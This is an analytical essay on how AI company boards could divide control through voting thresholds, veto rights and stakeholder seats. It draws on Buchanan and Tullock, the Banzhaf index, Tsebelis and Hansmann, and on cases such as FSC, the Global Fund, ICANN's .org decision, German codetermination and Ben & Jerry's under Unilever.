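A simple majority of five votes is best for the price, and eight votes are best for the weights. If the harm is *h*(9 − *k*), the total is lowest at *k* = 4 + *h*/2, so each increase of 2 in *h* justifies one more vote. Nobody can measure these quantities on a real board, but whatever the exact figures, a board should require more agreement for acts that could do more harm, so it needs more than one voting rule.

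Sometimes no voting rule is good enough. Buchanan and Tullock compare the total cost of each rule with the cost of taking no collective action. If never publishing the weights would cost a member 30 in lost benefits, she should prefer any rule requiring six or more votes to a ban on publication, but she should prefer the ban to a five-vote rule, which would cost her 33. If never publishing would cost her only 20, even the eight-vote rule would cost her more than a ban, and she should want the company's rules to forbid publication.

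The model is weakest where members know in advance which side they will be on. An investors' representative on an AI board, for example, can expect to favour most releases. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society with predictable, lasting coalitions, one of which starts with a clear advantage. The model also leaves out harm to people who have no vote. Nine investors could vote unanimously to publish weights that criminals then used against a hospital.

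### What happens when the vote fails

The calculation assumed that the weights would stay secret unless enough members voted to publish them. If management could instead publish unless eight members voted to stop it, publication could go ahead even with seven members opposed and two in favor. Under the first rule, the same seven could have kept the weights secret. A supermajority requirement protects whichever outcome follows from a failed vote, so a board has to choose that outcome before it decides how many votes to require.

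If all nine members of a board vote by simple majority, it doesn't matter whether supporters or opponents of publication need the votes, because when fewer than five support it, at least five oppose it. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about simple majority, but its equal treatment of both sides is a good reason to use it when neither wrongly publishing nor wrongly withholding is clearly worse.

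With a dangerous new model, releasing it by mistake is usually worse than pausing by mistake, because the company can end a pause next week but cannot recall published weights. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project to stop at set checkpoints and continue only after its staff had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. Once a model is in public use, however, "no change" means leaving it there. If criminals start using it to hack hospitals, a rule that requires eight votes to withdraw it would make them harder to stop. The company should therefore write its rules about particular acts, such as publishing or withdrawing a model, rather than about "change".

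Absences can also change how much agreement a decision needs. If a decision needs five votes from a board of nine and three members are away, five of the six present must agree. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, reports that the European Parliament concentrated its votes on Wednesdays because absences made an absolute majority hard to reach. If a decision needs only a majority of those present, it can pass too easily. With a quorum of five, three members could approve a release for the whole board, and a chair who wanted the release could call the meeting while the sceptics were travelling.

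### Why votes are not the same as power

A member has power over a decision only if changing her vote could change the result. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting the winning combinations of voters that would lose without her.

Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first shareholder can win with the second, the third, or both, and her votes are necessary in all three cases. The second shareholder's votes are necessary only when he and the first vote without the third, and the third's only when she and the first vote without the second. That makes five cases in which a shareholder is necessary, so the index gives the first shareholder 3/5 of the power and the other two 1/5 each, even though one holds 49 votes and the other holds 1.

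A party with 50.1% of the votes controls every decision made by simple majority. Anthropic's seven founders together hold that share on general shareholder matters, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can direct the whole 50.1%.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf used the index in 1965 to criticise the county board of Nassau County, New York. By his account, three of its six members held 5 of the 30 votes between them but could never change a result. The same can happen on the board of an AI project. Suppose a board of nine has four outside members with no financial stake, three members chosen by investors and two elected by staff, and each group always votes together.

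| Votes required | Groups that can win | Power of outside members (4) | Power of investors (3) | Power of staff (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Outside members with either other group | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 7 | Outside members with investors | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | All three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Raising the threshold from six to seven takes away all the staff's power, although they keep both seats. A company could present the change as an extra safeguard.

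The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it measures power under the voting rules and ignores how members actually tend to vote. If the staff own shares and nearly always side with the investors, the two groups form a bloc of five. Under simple majority, that bloc has all the power and the four outside members have none. Under a six-vote rule, the bloc would need the support of at least one outside member.

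### Who can say no, and who makes the proposal

Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. He predicts that existing policy will be harder to change when there are more veto players or when they disagree more. He gives the example of European governments, which in practice decided by unanimity until they agreed in 1987 to use a weighted majority for many laws. Hundreds of proposals followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The governments wanted a single market anyway, which may explain part of the speed. Not all studies of government reform have supported the theory, and some have found that economic crises matter more than disagreement among veto players.

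The positions of veto holders can matter as much as their number. Suppose an AI company's policy requires 16 weeks of safety testing before any release. The investors would like none, a safety trustee thinks 12 weeks is right, and both hold vetoes. The trustee will accept any period between 8 and 16 weeks, because each is closer to her ideal than the present policy. The investors will accept those too. Giving a veto to a staff representative who wants 4 weeks would not change which periods are acceptable, because she also prefers all of them to 16 weeks. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", since her views lie between those of people who already have vetoes. If the policy had started at 10 weeks, it could not have changed, because the investors would have vetoed any increase and the trustee would have vetoed any decrease.

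The choice among the acceptable periods depends on who makes the offer. If the investors can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they will propose just over 8 weeks. If the trustee makes the offer, she will propose 12. Management usually drafts what an AI board votes on, so a trustee with only a veto will tend to get the worst policy she is willing to accept. The right to put her own proposal to a vote could add several weeks of testing.

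Political scientists often say that vetoes make promises easier to keep but make it harder to adapt to events, and *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* says most work on the subject takes this trade-off for granted. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad, because that depends on whether the existing policy is worth keeping. A veto over ending safety tests helps a project keep a useful promise, but extending that veto to changes in the tests could preserve ones that newer models have learned to pass without being safe.

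### The cost of owners who want different things

Disagreement costs a company money even when nobody uses a veto. Henry Hansmann developed the main theory of these costs in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), and his 2006 chapter follows the same approach. He defines an owner as someone with both the right to control a firm and the right to its profits. Giving ownership to one of the groups that deal with the firm, such as lenders, workers or customers, protects that group from exploitation, but its members must then supervise the managers and reach decisions together. The cheapest arrangement gives ownership to the group with the lowest total cost of supervising managers, making joint decisions and dealing with everyone else by contract.

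Hansmann finds that when a firm has only two or three owners, they often have different interests, such as when one supplies the money and another runs the business, and they can negotiate their differences. In larger groups, owners nearly always have very similar stakes. Many farm cooperatives handle a single crop, giving up the benefits of variety so that their members want the same things. Law firms have sometimes divided profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments about who deserved more. Members of a single group can still disagree. According to a law journal's review of *The Ownership of Enterprise*, older workers may prefer safer policies than younger ones.

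The rarity of mixed ownership is a serious warning for anyone who wants investors, staff, governments and the public to own an AI project together. But Hansmann admits that he lacks systematic evidence on how quickly mixed ownership becomes rarer as the number of owners grows, and he cannot say whether the main problem is the arguing or the bad decisions that follow it. His test also leaves out people who don't deal with the firm. A firm can run efficiently for its investors, workers and customers while putting everyone else at risk, so the rarity of mixed ownership doesn't show that outsiders should have no control rights.

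The warning also applies less strongly to narrow rights. A trustee who can block publishing the weights doesn't need to agree with investors about salaries, prices or dividends. Hansmann's evidence therefore supports giving outsiders a say in a few decisions and leaving the rest to people who want roughly the same thing.

### A sample division of decisions

The table applies these ideas to the invented board of four outside members, three investor representatives and two staff representatives. The thresholds are based on all nine members, whether or not they attend.

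| Decision | Who decides | If they do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, prices, routine updates, withdrawing any model | Management | No vote needed |
| Budget; choice of chief executive; a training run much larger than the last; release of a model that passed its safety tests; return of a withdrawn model | Five of nine | Last year's budget and the present chief executive stay; the training or release does not happen |
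| Release of a model that failed a safety test; publication of weights; letting a model act with much less human supervision; changes to these rules | Eight of nine | The act does not happen |
| Emergency stop to training or to a release | Any one member | The stop ends after 14 days unless five members extend it |

Management keeps the decisions that must be made quickly or are easy to reverse. It can withdraw a model within an hour but needs the board's consent to bring it back. Hastings-Woodhouse would also give her board the power to approve new training and wider permissions for AI systems. Training would need approval because a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals its weights.

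Reaching eight votes requires at least three outside members to agree, even if investors and staff vote together. Changes to the rules also need eight votes, because otherwise five members could lower the threshold and then release the failed model.

A single member can call an emergency stop because she may be the only one who has seen the evidence. She should have to give her reasons in writing, and a stop should be allowed only once per release. Otherwise, all nine members could call stops in turn and delay a release for 126 days without winning a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let technical staff trigger a pause, since they work with the models and would notice a danger first.

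Under these rules, the head of product would need eight directors to agree before she could release the model that broke into a protected network. She might need only five if she persuaded management to record the test as a pass. The head of safety testing should therefore report results directly to the board, and any two directors should be able to have outsiders repeat a test before the board votes.

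## How do bodies in other fields divide control among rival groups?

Three international bodies have long divided control among rival groups under rules like those of the invented board. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets the standards behind a label for responsibly produced wood and paper. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for health programmes. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates internet domain names, such as those ending in .com or .org.

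### Equal votes for loggers and environmentalists

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has more than 1,000 members, including forestry companies, campaign groups and Indigenous organisations, according to FSC's *Governance*. If every member had an equal vote, the companies could take control by enrolling more companies. FSC's statutes, *Estatutos* (2026), prevent this by sorting members into an economic, a social and an environmental chamber, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the richer North and the poorer South each hold half the votes.

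The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) divides its votes equally among six groups. Individuals can together hold at most 10% of a group's votes, which limits what a company could gain by signing up its employees. If a group contains 20 organisations, each has about 0.75% of FSC's total vote. If 80 more join, each has about 0.15%, and the other five groups' shares stay the same.

According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part. Abstentions count towards that quorum but not towards the result. The table shows how three imaginary motions would fare.

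| Economic chamber in favour | Environmental | Social | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 95% | 77% | Fails in the economic chamber |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails to reach two thirds |
| 55% | 75% | 75% | 68% | Passes |

Half of a chamber can block a motion. For example, if all the economic members from the South vote no, their chamber cannot reach a majority, even though they hold only a sixth of the total vote.

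FSC's board follows a similar rule. Members elect twelve directors, two from each of the six groups. When the directors cannot reach consensus, a decision needs seven votes, including at least two from each chamber. Three directors from the same chamber can therefore block it. The chair has no casting vote, and the board cannot change the members' decisions.

The equal weighting does not extend to the agenda. FSC surveyed its members to set the order of debate on policy motions at its 2025 assembly in Panama (FSC, 2025). Every response counted equally, so the chamber with the most members had the most influence. Any motion the assembly did not reach lapsed.

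### When the veto holders agree

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had long refused to certify most plantations on land cleared of natural forest since 1994. At its 2022 assembly in Bali, the board proposed to admit plantations that had replaced forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight, a group of environmental investigators, reported in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* that many of the clearances had been illegal and involved abuses of Indigenous people, and that the pulp and paper industry had lobbied for the change for years. The environmental chamber could have blocked the motion alone, but the motion passed with large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups were more enthusiastic about it than the companies were.

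The vote shows that a chamber's veto protects an interest only when the chamber's members choose to use it, though supporters could reasonably argue that the chance of a certificate gives owners a reason to repair past damage that excluded owners lack. Earthsight also accused industry of blocking other reforms at the same meeting, but the economic chamber did not block everything that might cost employers money. FSC UK reports that members approved two motions on workers' rights, one of which lets workers elect their own safety representatives.

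Indigenous people, who live in many of the forests concerned, have no chamber of their own. The statutes assign each of their organisations to one of the three chambers according to whether its main purpose is commercial, social or environmental, which splits their votes. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists a 2025 proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber, but the statutes as amended that October still provide for three. Adding a chamber requires a majority in each existing one, so groups that would lose voting power must agree to it.

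Greenpeace International, which had helped to found FSC, let its membership lapse in March 2018, saying it no longer trusted FSC alone to protect forests consistently. FSC lost a famous endorsement, which matters because its main product is a trusted label. The environmental groups that stayed gained Greenpeace's share of the votes. If the strictest members are the first to leave, a chamber can become more accommodating without any change in the rules.

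The evidence on whether certification helps forests is mixed. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) compared certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and found no evidence that certification had reduced deforestation. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts and colleagues, 2024) used camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and recorded more large mammals in the certified ones, probably because those companies did more to keep hunters out. Neither study tested the voting rules, and a standard written by industry alone might have had similar effects.

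FSC's income could also influence its standards. Besides dues and grants, it collects royalties from companies that use its trademarks, which gives it a financial reason to keep companies in the scheme, even though they have only a third of the votes.

### Donors and recipients at the Global Fund

The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) divide the twenty voting seats on its board equally between donors and implementers, with one vote per seat. The ten donor seats go to eight donor representatives, one representative of a private foundation and one of the private sector. The ten implementer seats go to seven representatives of developing countries, two of non-governmental organisations and one of communities living with AIDS, tuberculosis or malaria. Each constituency decides how to choose its own representative. The DCNGO Delegation, which represents organisations in developing countries, describes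 the aim as equality between those who provide most of the money and those who run the programmes.

The board must first seek consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion then needs two thirds of the members present in each group. Suppose the donors want to end grants to middle-income countries. All twenty members attend, and all ten donors and six of the ten implementers vote in favour. The motion fails with 80% of the votes because it needed seven implementers' votes. A different motion could pass with only fourteen votes if seven came from each group.

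These numbers depend on attendance. The board can meet with six members from each group, as long as the chair or vice-chair is there. A motion then needs only four votes from each group, so eight of the twenty members could pass it and three could block it.

The bylaws also allow decisions without a vote. A motion ordinarily passes this way unless four members of either group object, but a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object. If all ten implementers but only three donors objected to a refusal, it would still pass. Although the two groups have equal power over most decisions, this rule makes funding easier to refuse than to approve.

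A fixed balance between groups makes it harder to admit anyone new. *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*, by Aidspan, an independent organisation that monitored the Global Fund, describes an early board on which the representative of communities living with the diseases the Fund fights had no vote. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* records a change that counted her seat in the implementers' vote and gave the donors an eighth government seat. This gave the communities a vote while keeping the balance between implementers and donors. When new donor countries later asked for a place, the board could not agree on where to put them. Garmaise, in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board*, reports that the board gave them a non-voting seat as an interim measure.

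The balance came under more serious strain in 2011, when Germany and several other donors held back payments after reports of fraud in some grants. An independent panel investigated the Fund's controls, and de los Reyes (2011) reported in September that the Fund would overhaul its governance. Two months later, the board cancelled its next round of grants because it did not have enough money. The implementers could have vetoed almost any motion the donors proposed, but they could not make the donors pay. The Fund recovered and kept its two voting groups, so equal votes can survive a dispute between parties with very unequal means.

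### Who stopped the sale of .org?

ICANN is a California nonprofit funded mainly by fees from the companies that run and sell domain names. It has sixteen voting directors, according to the technology news site BTW Media. A nominating committee proposes eight, and groups representing network operators, domain businesses and ordinary users propose seven. The sixteenth is ICANN's president. Unlike members of the Global Fund's board, the directors must use their own judgement and do not represent the groups that proposed them.

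Until 2016, ICANN carried out its central technical work under a contract with the US government, which gave the government leverage over it. As that contract neared its end, a working group proposed new powers for ICANN's users and suppliers. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 04* (2016) lists these powers, which include rejecting a budget, blocking changes to the bylaws, removing a director and recalling the whole board. An association called the Empowered Community now holds them. Its members are five bodies representing network operators, country domains, generic domains, users and governments.

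According to BTW Media, an individual who wants a director removed must first persuade one of the five bodies to accept her petition under its own rules. Most contested actions then need the support of at least one more body before they go to a public forum and a final decision. The thresholds for that decision are deliberately high. The association held its first such forum in June 2017, on a plan to move the handling of some complaints to a new board committee, according to Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017).

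A much larger dispute began in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. Charities all over the world use .org addresses, and many feared higher prices or censorship. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The registry's contract with ICANN meant that the sale needed ICANN's consent.

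The Empowered Community had no vote on this, because none of its powers covered a change in a registry's ownership. It could have threatened to remove directors who approved the sale, but a removal would probably have come too late to undo the sale. Opponents lobbied instead. ICANN says its board considered more than 30 letters from stakeholders and views expressed at a public forum. Ethos responded to the criticism by promising legally binding commitments and a stewardship council to watch over the registry. The board doubted that the council would be "truly independent" of the company's financial interests, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported.

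California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, was in a stronger position because his office supervises the state's nonprofits, including ICANN. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records that the office asked for information in January 2020 and urged ICANN on 15 April to reject the sale. ICANN then postponed its decision, according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020), and refused consent on 30 April. SiliconANGLE reports that the board objected to the secrecy about who the investors were and to the debt, which it thought would benefit the Internet Society and the investors rather than .org's users.

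Nonprofit Quarterly (2020) credits both the stakeholders and Attorney General Becerra for the ICANN board's refusal. The stakeholders had raised several of the board's stated objections months earlier, and without their protests Becerra might never have taken an interest. But the board had known of that criticism for months and refused only after his letter. ICANN also risked a lawsuit either way, and Domain Name Wire suggests that it may have weighed a court fight with Ethos against one with Becerra. The timing makes it likely, but does not prove, that Becerra's letter was decisive. The power to remove directors played no visible part in the decision.

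### Forty initiatives and the people they affect

Three cases are too few to show how often shared control works. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines forty multi-stakeholder initiatives, including FSC, that set international standards affecting human rights. Most cover farming and forestry, mining and energy, or consumer goods. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, deals specifically with technology companies. The nonprofit, which began at Harvard Law School, based its conclusions on a decade of work. Its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules and observed some of their meetings.

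Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both companies and civil society groups, but only five (13%) included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or communities near a mine. The Global Fund, which was not in the sample, does better than most by including affected communities, but they have only one of its twenty votes.

MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed as a way to protect people from corporate abuse. Most could not detect violations adequately, and victims seldom had an effective way to get a remedy. An initiative could get good results while its corporate members were committed to change, but could do little once that commitment ended. MSI Integrity still thought such bodies were useful for learning and building trust. It wanted governments to regulate as well, and it saw more promise in schemes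 that workers design and can legally enforce.

The review drew a series of responses, which *Rethinking MSIs* (Evans and Ostrow, 2020) discusses. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published one titled "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast". The review's researchers mostly studied rules and people's experience of them, and could not observe what would have happened to the same workers without an initiative. The review's lack of evidence that the initiatives protected people therefore does not show that they made no difference. The finding about seats is more reliable because it rests on a simple count.

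### What an AI project could borrow

The easiest rule to borrow is the Global Fund's requirement of two thirds in each group. The invented AI board had four outside members and five insiders, who represented investors and staff, and it needed eight votes to release a model that had failed a safety test. Requiring two thirds of each side would mean three outside members and four insiders, or seven votes. Two opponents on the same side could still block a release, but one on each side no longer could.

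Separate majorities also protect outside members if the board grows. If the company added three more investor seats, eight insiders could reach the old threshold of eight votes without any outside member. Under the two-group rule, they would still need three outside members. FSC's chambers work the same way, because enrolling more companies does not increase the companies' share of the vote.

These procedures would be too slow for many decisions about AI. FSC must give 60 days' notice of a general assembly, and ICANN took more than five months to decide on .org. The company with the failed model has two weeks to decide, and an emergency could leave it only hours. The Global Fund lets its chair and vice-chair, who come from opposite groups, take urgent decisions together between meetings. If they disagree, the chair decides alone. An AI board could safely use the same rule to stop a release,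 but not to approve one, since the chair might be the person who most wanted the release.

An AI project would also have to keep some information secret from most of its members. A thousand FSC members can debate a proposed logging standard in public, but if a model broke into a protected network, publishing its exact method would help other attackers. Only a few trusted representatives could see the method, and the groups they represented would have trouble judging whether they had voted well.

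An AI project also depends on investors who expect a financial return. The Global Fund's donors don't seek a profit, which helps to explain why they accept equal votes with the people who receive their money. Investors who dislike such terms can fund a rival developer. Even if they accept the terms, an AI company that needs billions of dollars for its next round of computing will find them hard to refuse. The Global Fund's board faced this problem in 2011, when donors held back their payments. The physics laboratory CERN and the satellite organisation Intelsat are closer precedents for sharing expensive technology, but they relied on governments for much of their money.

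Finally, an AI company has less reason than FSC to fear a critic's departure. FSC sells a label that loses value when environmentalists disown it, so Greenpeace could hurt FSC by leaving. Most customers of an AI company would keep using a capable model after an outside director resigned in protest. Her resignation would matter more if it had further consequences, such as a duty to explain her reasons to an official with the kind of authority Becerra had over ICANN.

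## What happened when companies shared control with workers or guardians of a mission?

Some profit-making companies are closer models for an AI project than FSC, ICANN or the Global Fund, because they have kept their shareholders while giving other people some formal power.

Lucian Bebchuk, the Harvard professor who commented on SpaceX, doubts that a company will serve other stakeholders while shareholders choose all its directors. He and Roberto Tallarita make the case in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). As Fried and Reiter (2026) summarise it in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, directors who owe their seats to investors, and whose pay often depends on the share price, have strong reasons to put shareholders first. A public promise doesn't change those reasons. In 2019 the chief executives of 181 large US companies signed a statement committing themselves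 to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved signing it, and only one of the 48 that answered said that its board had.

In *Shareholderism Versus Stakeholderism* (2021), a reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, the Oxford economist Colin Mayer argued that the law could commit companies to a purpose other than shareholder value, which would change directors' duties. That is true in principle, but a new duty does little if only shareholders can enforce it, as in a Delaware public benefit corporation. A more direct answer is to let people other than shareholders choose some of the directors.

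### How German workers share a board

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. Under a system called codetermination, workers elect some of the supervisory board's members, generally a third in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000.

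Shareholders can outvote workers even when each side holds half the seats on the supervisory board. If the board cannot elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the workers' representatives choose the deputy. When a vote is tied, the board votes again, and the chair casts an extra vote if the second vote is also tied. On a board of twelve, six united shareholder representatives can therefore beat six united worker representatives by seven votes to six. If each side votes as a bloc, the shareholders have all the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

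Workers gain influence when the shareholder representatives disagree among themselves. If one of the six sides with the workers, the workers win seven to five, and there is no tie for the chair's extra vote to break. Under the one-third rule, three worker representatives on a board of nine would need two of the six shareholder representatives to join them. The coal and steel industries have a stricter version, dating from 1951, in which a neutral member breaks ties.

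Volkswagen's workers have a stronger right over factories. A special law requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or relocating one, so the workers' half can block the decision. The workers have an interest in using this veto because it protects their jobs. It did not protect the people who breathed the exhaust of diesel cars that Volkswagen had fitted with software to cheat emissions tests. US regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The worker representatives may not have known about the software, and workers had not elected them to look for it.

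### Firms founded on either side of a reform

Economists long suspected that codetermination would discourage investment. Once a company has paid for a factory, the owners cannot take the money back out, so workers with power on the board could demand higher wages. Owners who expect this would build less. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and AI investors might raise it about staff seats, since a data centre is just as hard to turn back into cash.

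Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested the idea in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) using a reform that took effect on 10 August 1994. They needed the reform because companies with worker directors differ from those without in size and in much else, so a simple comparison would not isolate the directors' effect. Until then, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, apart from some family firms. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. Two similar firms could therefore be subject to different rules for decades because one had incorporated a few months before the other.

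Firms founded earlier might still differ for other reasons, such as the state of the economy when they began. The researchers checked for this by making the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules the reform had not changed.

The results contradicted the hold-up prediction. Firms with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker. They did not pay comparable workers higher wages or pass on a larger share of their profits. They outsourced less work and employed somewhat more skilled staff. The researchers found no clear effect on profitability, though their data could not rule out a small gain or loss. They suggest that workers may have used their seats to bargain for investment, or that regular contact made each side more willing to trust the other.

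This evidence is unusually good because the date of incorporation assigned the rule almost at random. It applies to small firms where workers held a minority of seats, in a country with strong unions and elected works councils. It doesn't show what would happen if workers could outvote the owners.

The German evidence weakens the argument that staff seats would frighten investors away from an AI project, and it gives no reason to think that staff would slow the project down. The German workers apparently wanted more investment, and the staff of an AI company might want more computing power and faster growth. Someone else would still need to represent outsiders, such as a hospital that a failed model could attack.

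### Foundations that own companies

Some companies answer mainly to a foundation, which has a stated purpose instead of owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the publicly traded Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, but only about 28% of the shares. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey with about 80% of the votes. Fried and Reiter describe both owners as run by self-appointed people, and neither has had a long conflict with its company's outside investors.

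They attribute this to the owners' purposes. The Hershey trustees must keep funding the school, and would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives. One is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, which it can largely meet by keeping its votes. The other three are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which it pays for with money from the company. An investor who wants Novo Nordisk to sell more medicine therefore has little reason to disagree with a foundation that wants to fund more research.

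In July 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they wanted to sell their controlling stake, and the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell back to $65. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, part of it borne by the children the trust exists to help. California's attorney general probably saved .org from a bad sale, but the Hershey case shows that an official with the same kind of authority can use it to benefit people outside the mission.

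In 2025 the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk prevailed in a dispute with the company's board over how to change the board's membership. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their peak the year before. The board proposed adding some new members while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted a larger and faster change. In October the company announced that the two sides could not agree and that the chair, Helge Lund, would leave with six other independent directors. Only one of the eight directors whom shareholders had elected to the twelve-member board stayed, and he ran the foundation's investment company. At a meeting in November the foundation used its votes to install its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, as chair of the company.

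The independent directors could not resist, because a shareholder with a majority of the votes could remove them. Danish law lets employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, and Novo Nordisk's four employee directors stayed, but they had no vote on who replaced the other seven. The foundation's complaint was commercial, which fits Fried and Reiter's view that its mission depends on the company's success. It fits less well with their claim that foundation control insulates a company from market pressure, since an impatient hedge fund would have wanted much the same thing.

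A foundation of this type could be a patient owner of an AI company and spend the profits well. But its trustees would depend on those profits, so they would have little more reason than other owners to hold back a profitable model that harmed strangers.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics as well as its flavours. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to keep a separate Ben & Jerry's board with powers that Unilever could not simply override.

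Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could request the removal of an independent director. Fried and Reiter call such directors self-appointed mission guardians. The contracts divided the company's powers as follows.

| Subject | Who had the power |
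|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
| Finance, operations and staff | The chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility, working with the chief executive |
| Licences and other uses of the brand | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that it reasonably judged to damage the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

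Some decisions fell under both headings of the division. A licence to make and sell the ice cream abroad, for example, is part of the company's operations and also a use of its brand. The mission was equally open to dispute. The company's articles described it as "progressive" and "nonpartisan", and the contracts listed eleven priorities, including sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. The objectives could change over time as long as they stayed consistent with the historical mission. The independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and could pass any resolution they liked, but everyone who would have to carry it out reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

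For twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not. The board supported flavours for progressive causes. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever backed down. If that account is right, the board did its job as guardian of the mission by winning a concession for people who had no vote.

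### The licence in Israel

The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in the West Bank and other land beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Since about 2014, activists had pressed the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit in California, became the board's chair in 2018 and took up the issue. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements.

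By Fried and Reiter's account, Israeli law forbids a seller to refuse customers because of where they live in the territory under Israel's control, so Zinger could not lawfully stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Tel Aviv. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a sentence the chief executive had added against the board's wishes. The board protested in a statement to NBC, and Unilever said it was fully committed to its presence in Israel. The company had published two positions within a day because different groups controlled its policy and its website.

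Unilever took most of the blame. More than thirty US states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued for breach of contract, and others brought class actions in Israel and the United States.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories. These included the Hebrew brand names and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. Zinger's licence had six months left, but the board's attempt to end his sales helped him gain the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

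The board sued in July, and the parties settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Unilever then rejected the groups she picked, and an arbitrator decided in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. Mittal proposed two other groups, Unilever refused again, and in November 2024 the board went back to court. The board also accused Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza and of threatening to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied.

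### How the owner removed the guardians

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new firm, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors were required to sign Magnum's code of conduct and resigned instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), six of the eight sitting members had left by January 2026, and only the two linked to the parent company remained.

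The guardians also lost control of the money. Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025, saying that the trustees resisted an audit. The foundation had been receiving about $5 million a year, and in July 2026 it said it would close (Alfred, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*). Magnum insisted that it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

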